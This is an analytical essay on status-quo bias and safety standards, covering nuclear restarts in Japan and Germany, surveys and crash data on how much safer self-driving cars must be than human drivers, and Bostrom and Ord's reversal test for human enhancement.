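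Higher energy prices seem to have changed more minds. In April 2023, after Russia had cut gas supplies, 59% of Germans in the ARD-DeutschlandTrend poll thought that closing the last reactors was wrong. That February, an *Asahi Shimbun* poll found a majority of Japanese in favour of restarts for the first time since the accident. These changes fit Sunstein's account, since people began to weigh the cost of doing without the reactors once they saw it on their energy bills.

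### Restarts and reversals by late 2026

Japan has now restarted 15 reactors, according to *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026). The fifteenth is at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant, which belongs to TEPCO, the company that ran Fukushima Daiichi. Power Technology's *Japan’s nuclear restarts hit waste management and licensing hurdles, says GlobalData* (2026) puts the country's nuclear output at 101 TWh in 2025 and forecasts 123 TWh for 2035.

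Waste may limit the recovery more than public fear does. Yamaguchi (2026) reports in *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* that the cooling pools at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa and two other plants will be full in five years. The government is considering storing the waste permanently on Minamitorishima, a remote Pacific island. Safety rules also cause delays. Another reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa will start more than a year late because TEPCO has fallen behind in building its anti-terrorism facility, according to Haberler's *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (2026).

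Germany has not reversed its decision. The far-right party Alternative for Germany proposed restarting reactors in March 2026, and veterans of the anti-nuclear movement opposed it (CNA's *歐洲能源變局／另類選擇黨欲重啟核電 德國反核世代:不能再走回頭路* (2026)). In November an expert council of the think tank R21 called for a larger role for nuclear power (Euronews' *Kernenergie* (2026)). Restarting the reactors is now a much harder choice than extending their operation would have been. *Rückkehr zur Atomkraft* argues that a return to nuclear power would cost more than it was worth, although the study it comments on considers a return possible within four years. Believing that closing the reactors was a mistake is consistent with believing that reopening them would also be a mistake.

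*Fewer people in Germany ready to accept economic losses to save climate* (Wehrmann, 2026) describes a survey in which 52% of Germans would accept lower growth to protect the climate, down from nearly 65% in 2022. In another poll, 88% wanted the country to be independent of energy imports (Jendrischik (2026), *88 Prozent wollen unabhängig von Energieimporten sein*). That could favour reactors or wind farms, though Germany would have to import uranium for the reactors.

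Belgium's parliament repealed its 2003 phase-out law in May 2025. Taiwan closed its last reactor the same month. In an August referendum, about three-quarters of voters favoured restarting it, but turnout was too low for the result to count. In Switzerland, where voters approved a ban on new reactors in 2017, SRF's *Atomkraft* reports growing acceptance of building them. Despite new laws and more favourable polls, nuclear output has so far risen only slightly. nd.DerTag's *Die Energiewende ist entschieden* (2026) reports that nuclear's share of the world's electricity has fallen to 8.8%, the lowest in 45 years, because total demand and renewable power have grown much faster.

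## Self-driving cars and the demand that they be much safer than people

After Fukushima, governments shut down reactors that had run for decades. The debate over self-driving cars is about how safe a new technology must be before people allow it. Any car safer than the driver it replaces would reduce harm, but many people say they want cars several times as safe. Waymo, the largest American operator, now seems to meet that standard for injuries on city streets, but its permits are still in dispute.

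### Four or five times as safe

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, measured this demand indirectly. They analysed the answers of 499 people in China, whom interviewers had approached in places such as parks and shopping malls. One group judged traffic with human drivers, and the other judged a future in which cars drove themselves. Each person rated how acceptable they found a series of death rates, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people. More people accepted the lower rates, and the pattern was regular enough to fit a curve and estimate the rate that half of each group would accept.

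Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea and compared the two countries.

| Road deaths per 100,000 people a year | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Actual rate | 8.5 | 18.8 |
| Rate half of people accepted from human drivers | 1.0 | 0.21 |
| Rate half of people accepted from self-driving cars | 0.22 | 0.05 |

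Averaged over several levels of acceptance, the self-driving cars had to be 5.5 times as safe as human drivers in Korea and 4.7 times as safe in China, measured by deaths. For injuries, the ratios were 4.0 and 2.4. A person with a typical loss-aversion coefficient (λ) of about 1.7 would want a car only 1.7 times as safe, so loss aversion alone can't account for the ratios for deaths.

The answers are a poor guide to what people will tolerate. Actual death rates were about eight times the rate that half of the Koreans accepted from human drivers and 90 times the rate that half of the Chinese accepted, yet people in both countries use the roads every day. The ratio between the rates accepted for self-driving and human-driven cars is more informative than either rate, because both groups answered on the same scale.

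To find out why people demand more safety from machines, Liu and colleagues asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a taxi as safe as the average human driver. Those who read that the taxi drove itself trusted it less (5.4 out of 10, against 6.4) and found its risk less acceptable (4.7 against 5.4). They also felt more fear, but only the lower trust explained the lower acceptance. A repeat with 273 Korean students gave the same result, except that fear helped explain why they were less willing to ride in the taxi.

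Finally, 120 young Koreans read that the self-driving taxi was five times as safe as a human driver. They trusted it about as much as the earlier students had trusted the human-driven taxi, and they were about as willing to accept its risk. Their fear was still higher, at 5.4 compared with 3.5.

### Drivers who think they are better than average

Someone who drives very safely has little to gain from a self-driving car that is only slightly safer than the average driver. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) suspected that many people want self-driving cars to be much safer than people because they wrongly believe they drive very safely themselves. They tested this in three preregistered studies with 4,566 Americans.

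The first study asked 1,745 people what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The median answer was 66%. Only 11% said they would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average human driver. Participants who rated their own driving more highly wanted the car to be safer before they would ride in it.

The 66% could be accurate. Drunk and distracted drivers raise the average crash rate, so most people could be safer than average. But only half of drivers can be safer than the median driver, and most of the 896 respondents in the second study put themselves in the top quarter. The typical respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers.

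People's inflated view of their own driving seemed to explain the high standard they set for self-driving cars. The third study, with 1,925 people, tested whether correcting that view would lower the standard. Half read about people's tendency to think they are better than average, with driving as one of the examples. On average, these people rated their own driving at the 61st percentile, while the others rated theirs at the 73rd. They also became less demanding of human drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars did not fall by any detectable amount.

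In the third study, participants wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68%. They therefore applied most of the high standard to human drivers too, and asked for 11 percentage points more from a self-driving car.

### The same crash with and without a driver

Liu and other colleagues reported in 2019 that people judged a crash involving a self-driving car to be more severe and less acceptable than the same crash involving an ordinary car, even when somebody else had caused it. The injuries were identical in both stories, so the higher severity rating looks like an error. The lower acceptability is easier to defend. If a self-driving car runs a red light, every car with the same software may have the same fault, whereas one human driver running a red light is weak evidence of how other people drive.

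People sometimes judge the human driver more harshly than the machine. When Edmond Awad and colleagues described cars in which a person and a computer shared the driving and both made a mistake, people blamed the person more.

Shariff and colleagues add that people particularly resent harm from something that was supposed to protect them. In experiments by Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff, participants awarded higher damages for a fire caused by a smoke alarm than for one caused by a refrigerator. They also preferred a vaccine that failed 2% of the time to one that failed 1% of the time but had a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. This is another example of omission bias, because the second vaccine was clearly better if the two kinds of harm were equally bad.

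Shariff and colleagues doubt that companies should promote self-driving cars mainly as a way to save lives, because every crash would then look like a broken promise. In polls by the American Automobile Association, the share of Americans too afraid to ride in one rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018, after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

### The cost of waiting for nearly perfect cars

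More people die if high standards delay a car that is already safer than human drivers. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that estimates yearly American road deaths with and without self-driving cars. The estimates depend on the user's assumptions about how fast travel grows, when the cars arrive, how quickly they spread, and how safe they are at first and later.

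RAND's *The Enemy of Good* used the model to compare two policies. One allowed cars that were 10% safer than the average driver, and the other waited until they were 75% or 90% safer. In the long run, waiting never saved more lives under any of the conditions, and in some cases it cost more than half a million. In two examples from RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), cars sold from 2020 save 1.1 million lives by 2070, and cars held back until 2040 save 580,000. (Kalra's spouse was president of a company developing self-driving vehicles, which RAND disclosed, adding that it had no influence on the work.)

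Critics can object that the early cars improve in the model because RAND assumed that cars learn from driving on public roads. A simplified calculation shows how much the result depends on this assumption. Suppose 40,000 people would die each year without self-driving cars. The lives saved in a year are then 40,000 × the cars' share of all miles × the share of deaths they avoid. As in RAND's examples, the early cars take 40 years to reach 80% of miles and the late ones take 30, and both spread at a steady rate.

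| Assumption | Lives saved by 2070 |
|---|---|
| Sold from 2020, 10% safer at first and 90% safer by 2035 | 840,000 |
| The same, but 90% safer only by 2040 | 820,000 |
| The same as the first row, but spreading half as fast | 440,000 |
| Held back until 2040, when they are 90% safer | 430,000 |
| Sold from 2020, but never more than 10% safer | 100,000 |

The ratio between the first and fourth rows is about the same as in RAND's figures. Even if the cars didn't improve through use and became nearly perfect in 2040 either way, early sales would save almost as many lives. Early sales save more lives than waiting mainly because replacing a country's cars takes decades, and they start the process 20 years sooner. Waiting is better only if early cars stay mediocre while unsold ones improve, which is unlikely because a company could put the better software in both.

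The result depends much more on whether people use the cars. If early sales caused enough distrust to halve the speed at which the cars spread, the advantage would almost vanish. That is a serious possibility, since only 11% of people say they would ride in a car that is 10% safer. Kalra also feared that a backlash against one crash could stop the industry, and thought the best standard was somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

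### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. By its own figures, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, whoever was at fault. That makes the cars about 5.6 times as safe, more than the Korean and Chinese respondents demanded. The cars also had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, about 3 compared with the 58 human drivers would have had.

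| Area | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers' | Times as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 2.9 |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 3.5 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 6.2 |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 7.9 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 10 |

Waymo's crash rate is similar in every city, so its advantage depends largely on how often people crash in each one. It also depends on a correction for the 32% of human injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, without which the overall ratio would be about 3.8. The comparison leaves out freeways.

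*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which insurance claims for injuries were 92% lower than for human drivers in general and 90% lower than for people driving new cars with modern safety aids. The age of the human drivers' cars therefore explains little of the gap.

The record is too short to settle the question people in China and Korea answered, which was about deaths. Even if nobody had died in 271 million miles, the true rate could still be as high as 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, close to the average for American drivers. Proving that the cars were five times as safe would take well over a billion miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock had warned in *Driving to Safety* that such proof could take hundreds of millions or even hundreds of billions of miles.

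Waymo's history does not fit either of RAND's examples. *The Enemy of Good* described rapid improvement without widespread use as implausible. But *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a peer-reviewed comparison that found 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers after 7.1 million miles. The figure after 271 million is almost the same, although the methods have changed and the cars now drive in more places. Waymo's cars therefore passed the stricter standard of 75%, at least for injuries, while driving less than 0.01% of the miles Americans drive in a year, so their slow spread now has other causes.

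### Cruise, Waymo and the regulators

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to carry the public and to test without a driver.

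The DMV said it acted because the cars were unsafe and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise had shown officials video only up to the first stop, and they learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise replied that it had shown the whole video. Lawyers hired by Cruise later found that its staff had tried to play all of it over a poor connection and had not pointed out the dragging. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in late 2024.

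A regulator that cannot rely on a company to describe its worst crash has reason to doubt the company's other data. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, point out that the public crash reports do not include mileage. An outsider therefore needs the company's own figures to calculate a crash rate.

The DMV has been more welcoming to Waymo, and in November 2025 it greatly enlarged the area where the company may operate. In August 2026 the state's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, approved Waymo's service in Sacramento and San Diego (Campbell 2026, *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego*).

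Waymo has done worse on freeways. It stopped using them in May 2026 because its cars had driven into construction zones. Curry (2026), in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, counts 13 incidents in April and May. Freeway rides resumed in late July. On 5 November, three cars entered a closed section of Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Six days later the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every other market too.

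It is hard to call this decision biased. Waymo's crash comparison does not cover freeways, the fault had returned after the company tried to fix it, and the ban lasts only until Waymo corrects the fault. The same agency had expanded Waymo's territory a year earlier, so it doesn't seem to hold the cars to an impossible standard.

New York City has kept Waymo out. Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, attributes this to opposition from the mayor, the taxi lobby and labour unions. Protecting drivers' incomes is a different aim from avoiding crashes, so the decision is not evidence that New Yorkers overrate the danger. Still, if Waymo did as well in New York as in its other cities, its cars would prevent about three injury crashes for every million miles they took over from human drivers.

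### Whether the high standard is a bias

People who say they want a car five times as safe as a human driver may doubt claims that a car is that safe. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that the claim is true and a 10% chance that the car is really eight times as dangerous as a human driver. The expected danger is then 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 8 = 0.98 of a human driver's, so the person should be almost indifferent between the two. This fits the finding that lower trust, not fear, explained why students accepted less risk from the machine, although the story had told them that both taxis were equally safe. Such doubt was sensible at the time of the surveys, because no self-driving car had a long safety record. Waymo's record now makes it much less reasonable for driving on city streets.

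Cars endanger people who never agreed to ride in them, whether a person or a computer is driving. Waymo's cars have had 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers have. Concern for bystanders therefore justifies strict rules for both kinds of car, but not stricter rules for self-driving cars.

Liability gives people a better reason to treat machines differently. After a crash, the police can charge a human driver, while a victim of a self-driving car may have to sue a large company. People who care about this difference may want self-driving cars to crash less often to make up for it, but the surveys did not measure this. Regulators can close such gaps directly, and ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026) describes new California rules that close one.

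The strongest reason for caution is that cars with the same software can fail together. Suppose one fleet causes one death a year in separate accidents, and another usually causes none but has a 1% chance each year of a faulty update that kills 100 people. Both cause one death a year on average, but as with reactors, a person may reasonably fear the second more. It would also be hard to judge the second fleet's risk from its average crash rate until the bad year came. Waymo's construction-zone fault affected nearly 4,000 cars at once, but the company could take them all off the freeway in a day, which nobody can do with careless human drivers. Shared software is therefore more a reason to expand fleets gradually and watch them closely than to demand that each car be five times as safe.

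None of these reasons explains why most people place themselves in the top quarter of drivers, or why they rate identical injuries as more severe when a self-driving car is involved. These two findings are the best evidence of error. The extra 11 percentile points that people asked of self-driving cars could come from distrust, liability or bias, and the experiments cannot separate these causes.

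The studies also don't show whether crash statistics would lower the standard people set. Shariff and colleagues told people about a bias in how they judge themselves but gave them no crash figures. Liu and colleagues gave road-death statistics to everyone in their surveys, so they had no comparison group without them. The closest evidence comes from the taxi described as five times as safe, whose risk people accepted as readily as a human driver's. But its safety was a stated fact in a story, and the comparison group had answered in an earlier study. A better test would show Waymo's record to some people chosen at random, ask everyone what standard they want, and then record who takes a ride.

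## Human enhancement and the reversal test

A regulator can compare Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers. Nobody can make such a comparison for a technology that would raise human intelligence, because its main effects would be on how a whole society develops over generations. People have to judge it largely by intuition, which may be biased towards the status quo. In *The Reversal Test*, the philosophers Bostrom and Ord (2006) proposed a way to test for this bias.

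Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord use the example of a genetic treatment that raises intelligence safely and cheaply. They leave aside whether using it would be wrong in itself and ask only whether the long-term consequences would be good. Critics had predicted many bad ones, including that more intelligent people might get bored sooner, invent worse weapons or oppress everybody else. The bioethicist Søren Holm doubted that there would be much benefit if everyone shared the gain, just as a place at Oxford would carry less status if anyone could have one. The critics may be right, but they may also dislike the treatment because it is a change, and its supporters may like it because it is new.

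### The test step by step

1. Someone judges that raising a quantity, such as average intelligence, would have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask the same person whether lowering it, by an equally safe method, would have good consequences overall.
3. If they say yes, they do not favour the present level, and the test gives no reason to suspect status-quo bias.
4. If they say no, they believe that the present level is better than the levels just above and below it, and they must explain why.
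5. If they cannot explain it, there is reason to suspect status-quo bias.

Only a few of the many possible levels of average intelligence can be better than all nearby levels, so it would be a coincidence if the present level were one of them. Bostrom and Ord therefore put the burden of proof on anyone who rejects both an increase and a decrease. Failing to meet that burden does not prove the person wrong.

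The test works well against Holm's argument. If intelligence only gave people an advantage over one another, lowering everyone's intelligence by the same amount would harm nobody. Anyone who thinks it would do harm has accepted that intelligence has other benefits.

The reversal test works less well against opponents of very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to include the best one. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge this in a footnote, but it weakens one of their examples. The President's Council on Bioethics, an American advisory body, had worried about longer lives and said it would not want shorter ones. Bostrom and Ord reply that the council needs to argue for the present life span. But the council's worry was about "substantially longer lifespans", and it had said that the present average was not ideal.

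The philosopher Michael Sandel may pass the reversal test, because he objects that genetic enhancement would give parents too much control over their children and seems to think that parents already have too much.

### Refusing a change in both directions

Loss aversion can make a person fail the test. Suppose a small rise in intelligence would bring benefits of 30 units and drawbacks of 20, and a fall of the same size would bring a loss of 30 and a gain of 20.

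| How the person judges | Raising intelligence | Lowering intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct figures, λ = 1 | 30 − 20 = 10, accept | 20 − 30 = −10, refuse |
| Correct figures, λ = 2 | 30 − 40 = −10, refuse | 20 − 60 = −40, refuse |
| Drawbacks misjudged as 40, λ = 1 | 30 − 40 = −10, refuse | 40 − 30 = 10, accept |

The loss-averse person refuses both changes, while the person who exaggerates the drawbacks refuses the rise but should welcome the fall. Asking about the fall as well can therefore separate two errors that look the same when people are asked only about the rise. Someone with a loss-aversion coefficient of λ refuses both changes whenever the benefits are between 1/λ and λ times the drawbacks, or between about 0.6 and 1.7 times for the typical λ of 1.7.

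In the reversal test, Bostrom and Ord ask people who oppose raising a human trait, such as intelligence, whether they would also oppose lowering it. Opposing both changes may be a sign of status-quo bias. But someone with good reason to think the present level is best would also oppose both, so Bostrom and Ord let people defend that level.

### Four defences of the present level

Evolution may already have brought a trait to its best value. For example, the ratio of heart size to body size is probably about right, because natural selection would have removed worse ratios. Bostrom and Ord doubt that this holds for intelligence. Large brains need a lot of energy, which was a serious disadvantage when food was scarce but is a trivial one now. Narrow birth canals limited the size of babies' heads before caesarean sections existed. Evolution also favours traits that leave more descendants, whether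 or not they make anyone's life better.

The disruption from a change may also outweigh its benefits. Schools would need new curricula for cleverer children, for example. Bostrom and Ord answer that a society goes through such disruption once and keeps the benefits permanently. They accept this argument against making people taller, because if everyone were four inches taller, clothes, buildings and vehicles would no longer fit, and there would be no obvious benefit in return.

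Risk is a stronger reason to keep the present level of intelligence. Even if that level isn't the best, changing it could turn out much worse than expected. Bostrom and Ord reply that it could also turn out much better. If a tribe of Australopithecus, early relatives of humans, had debated whether to become as intelligent as we are, they could not have foreseen literature or music. More intelligent people might also be better at preventing disasters such as pandemics. This reply is only partly convincing, since more intelligent people might also be better at causing disasters, and a change that children inherit would be hard to undo. If small trials could reveal the effects, the argument for delaying irreversible decisions would apply, although it supports waiting, not refusing permanently.

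The last defence relies on a view some philosophers hold, that benefits count only if they go to people who already exist or will exist whatever we decide. On that view, parents who choose a more intelligent embryo benefit no child, because a different child would otherwise have been born. But the same view gives parents no reason to avoid embryos with disorders that cause severe intellectual disability. Most people think parents should avoid such embryos, and Bostrom and Ord argue that whatever reason applies there may also favour higher intelligence. The defence is weaker still for adults, who already exist and would be foolish to lower their own intelligence by swallowing lead paint. A huge increase might turn an adult into a different person, but children's minds also change enormously as they grow up, and we don't think they should stay as they are.

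Inequality causes more trouble for the reversal test than Bostrom and Ord's main argument suggests. If only the rich could buy the treatment, Bostrom and Ord would ask critics whether the world would be better if the rich suffered slight brain damage. Most critics would say no, and would then have to justify keeping the present level of cognitive ability. But raising or lowering the ability of a person of average standing would make society less equal. Bostrom and Ord concede that the present level is best for such a person as far as equality goes.

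People have also set many quantities deliberately. A government that has tried several speed limits may well have ended up near the best one, so it would be no coincidence if both higher and lower limits were worse. Bostrom and Ord observe that their reversal test may change fewer minds about economic policy, and suggest this is because people have more experience of thinking about such changes. Clarke (2016) argues that the test applies more narrowly than they believe, and that they overlooked one way of meeting the burden of proof. In *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, Janhonen defends status-quo bias itself, arguing that inherited inclinations probably have some lasting adaptive value. That may be true of some, but Bostrom and Ord's example of a sweet tooth shows how an inclination can outlive its usefulness.

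### A chemical in the water

Bostrom and Ord devised the double reversal test for people who rely on these defences, especially the costs of change and the argument about who benefits. In their thought experiment, a chemical that causes mild brain damage gets into the water supply, and nobody can remove it. People take a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence just enough to make up for the damage. Years later, the chemical is about to disappear. If people do nothing, they will become more intelligent than they have ever been.

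The test has four steps.

1. Someone thinks that raising intelligence and lowering it would both be bad.
2. Ask whether people should use the therapy to cancel the damage from the chemical.
3. If so, ask whether people should lower their intelligence again when the chemical disappears, for instance by putting poison in the water.
4. If not, there is a strong case that the therapy would have been good even if the chemical had never existed.

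Suppose the average score on some scale is 100, a chemical in the water lowers it by 5, and a therapy offsets the loss, keeping the average at 100. When the chemical disappears, the average rises to 105, the same as if people had taken the therapy in clean water. "Status quo" can therefore mean either the present level or not intervening. While the chemical is present, people act to keep the average at its present level. After it disappears, they would have to act again to keep it there, and most would rather let it rise.

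The answer in step 3 takes account of the four defences, because new school curricula and unknown risks would come with a score of 105 however people reached it. But it also includes the harm done by lowering intelligence again. Suppose a score of 105 would be 5 units worse for society than 100, and surgery to bring it down would cause 8 units of harm through danger and distress. People would be right to leave the higher score alone, even though raising it in the first place would have been a mistake. Poisoning the water is also so repellent that people may reject it for reasons unrelated to intelligence. A fairer version of the test would offer a free and harmless way to return to 100.

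Someone who accepts a rise that happens naturally but rejects the same rise from a treatment may be showing omission bias. Bostrom and Ord grant that acting and allowing may differ morally, but reply that they are asking only about consequences.

### Whether existing things deserve extra weight

*Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things, even when something more valuable could replace them. This supports a deeper objection to the reversal test that does not depend on the present level being the best. A person can value something as the particular thing it is, or because of a special relation to it. Cohen also thought that people must accept some things as given. The bias need not be absolute, so a large enough improvement can outweigh it.

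*Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel, 2015) illustrates the idea with the biblical story of Job. God allows Satan to kill Job's children and later gives Job ten more. Even if the new children are just as good, Job has reason to wish that the first ones had lived. The example is persuasive, but that may be because of a father's love for his children, which does not show that strangers should give extra weight to every valuable thing that exists.

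Bostrom and Ord define status-quo bias as an error. Nebel uses the term only for the tendency to prefer the existing option, and asks when that tendency is irrational. Many economists hold that a rational preference is one a person would keep if they were well informed and thought clearly. Nebel argues that these economists have no good reason to call the bias irrational, since it appears in experiments where more information would probably change nothing. They could call it arbitrary, but that only means that nothing about the existing option counts in its favour, and their theory doesn't include reasons of that kind.

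On the rival theory, the features of things give people reasons to prefer them. Cohen's principle fits this theory, and if it is true, favouring the status quo can be fully rational. But the principle protects only what is valuable. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to move British traffic to the right-hand side of the road without any expense or disruption. Most people would see no reason to prefer the left just because it is the present arrangement. Cohen's principle doesn't protect existing injustices either.

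Nebel suggests that raising or lowering intelligence might damage existing ways of life, which gives a critic some reason to reject both. Nebel considers this only a partial defense of the critic's position, because the benefits of a change may outweigh the damage. For example, if a rise in intelligence had benefits of 30 and drawbacks of 20, a critic who gave existing ways of life an extra 5 units of value would still accept it, while one who gave them an extra 15 would refuse it.

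The reversal test begs the question against this critic, because treating the lack of any other reason as a sign of bias assumes that being an existing thing of value is not itself a reason. Cohen thought that his view escaped the test anyway, because Bostrom and Ord considered only consequences. Nebel disagrees, since a world may be better because people preserve what they have reason to preserve. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen’s Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, examine whether Cohen's view raises a new challenge to enhancement. They suspect that the view is a form of status-quo bias, and Nebel shares that suspicion.

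Critics who rely on Cohen still have to say how much weight existing things deserve and apply that weight consistently. In the story of the chemical, people have built their lives around an average of 100 by the time it has left the water. These existing ways of life have value, so there is some reason to prevent the rise to 105. A critic who would do nothing to prevent it probably gives those ways of life too little weight to justify rejecting the treatment.

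Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, offers a less demanding version, in which people become attached to the things in their lives and find it painful to lose them. This pain can be counted as a harm of changing, like any other consequence. The harm would probably shrink over time, as new generations became attached to whatever they grew up with.

### Liking things because they exist

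Bostrom and Ord needed evidence that people generally favour the status quo before they could suspect this bias in debates about enhancement. They cite the 1988 experiments on investments and a study by Hartman, Doane and Woo of Californian electricity customers, some with reliable service and others with frequent power cuts. Both groups chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with reliable service, 60.2% chose what they had and 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the other group, 58.3% chose what they had and 5.8% chose the more reliable service. These gaps are very large, but customers were not assigned to the groups at random and may have adapted to the service they had.

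The University of Arkansas' *Longer is Better?* describes five cleaner experiments by the psychologists Scott Eidelman, Jennifer Pattershall and Christian Crandall, who varied what people heard about how long something had existed. People preferred a university requirement when it was the existing one, and preferred it more strongly when they heard it had been in place longer. They also rated acupuncture, a painting, a tree and a piece of chocolate more highly when they believed these were older.

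Age can be a reasonable clue to quality, because bad medical practices and bad products tend to disappear. The chocolate is therefore the most telling case, because people could taste it and its age should have mattered little to them. *Change resistance moderates existence and longevity biases* (2016) reports that the tendency depends on how much a person resists change, and that Americans who identified more strongly as Republicans were the ones who favoured a long-standing practice.

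### Technologies older than the people who judge them

Smiley and Fisher (2022), in *The golden age is behind us*, asked whether people prefer technologies that existed before they were born. They ran four studies with 2,454 American adults. In the first, about 400 people read about aerogel, an extremely light solid made by replacing the liquid in a gel with gas. Some read that it was invented 15 years before they were born, and others that it was invented 15 years after, so a reader born in 1980 saw either 1965 or 1995. Everyone read that aerogel was now widely used, and rated its effect on society from −3 to +3. Those who believed it was older than they were rated it 0.25 standard deviations higher, or about a quarter of a point.

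*Replication of Study 1 by Smiley & Fisher (2022, Psychological Science)* (Wu, 2025) repeated the experiment with 396 people. The average ratings were 1.15 and 1.04, a difference of 0.10 standard deviations that could easily be chance. Excluding people who already knew of aerogel or misremembered its date made little difference. The original effect could still be real, because a sample of that size would miss an effect of 0.25 standard deviations about three times in ten. Averaging the two studies gives an effect of a little under 0.2 standard deviations, less than half the omission bias that Feldman's group measured in moral judgements.

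Each participant saw one of two dates 30 years apart, so people may have liked the aerogel with the earlier date because it was older, not because it predated their birth. If only the aerogel's age mattered, older participants should have given higher ratings, since they saw earlier dates. Wu found no such pattern, but other differences between older and younger people may have hidden it.

In the other three studies, people rated real technologies, and their age when each one appeared strongly predicted their opinion of it. According to Klement's *Good old times, innovation edition*, one study asked 804 Americans about inventions from the microwave oven (1955) to the Xbox 360 (2005). The older respondents were when something was invented, the worse they thought its influence on society was. Fisher, in *Why are people biased against new technology?* (Nautilus, 2022), attributes this to people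 seeing whatever existed before they were born as part of how the world works.

Because a person's age at the time of an invention is the year of the invention minus the year of their birth, the trend could also arise if people of every age thought less of newer inventions, such as the Xbox, than of older ones, such as the microwave. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* supports that possibility. Its participants generally believed that newer technologies and social changes corrupted the young more than earlier ones did, with a rank correlation of 0.67 between an item's date and how corrupting they thought it was. They may partly be right, since a games console affects a child's day differently from a microwave oven.

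Other evidence points in the opposite direction. In four preregistered experiments, *The innovation bias* tracked people's hand movements as they chose between an existing product and a newer one, such as a car and a self-driving car, and found that their hands drifted towards the newer one. This shows that people don't recoil from everything new, though a quick movement is not a considered opinion about what is good for society.

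None of these experiments concerned intelligence, and an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations is too small to explain why many people firmly reject enhancement. Bostrom and Ord's claim that status-quo bias may cause much of the opposition therefore needs more support than these studies provide. *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* gives the historical example of coffee, which makes people more alert and which some countries banned before it became ordinary. But coffee is a convenient choice because people remember the early fears about it as foolish, while early fears about cigarettes would have been justified.

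### Whether the question changes minds

*Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* describes the reversal test as a tool for removing bias. Bostrom and Ord support the test by argument and report no experiment in which people took it. A change in people's considered judgements after the test does not prove, as they claim, that the earlier judgements were biased. People may change their answer because they are embarrassed at having no reason ready, or because the question suggests which answer the questioner wants.

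An experiment could check whether the reversal test corrects a bias or only pushes people towards change. Researchers would ask a random half of the participants whether lowering intelligence would be good, and then ask everyone about raising it. They would do the same for height, where Bostrom and Ord think keeping the status quo is defensible. If the question about lowering made people more favourable to higher intelligence but not to greater height, it would probably be correcting a bias. If it made them more favourable to both, it would only be pushing them towards change.
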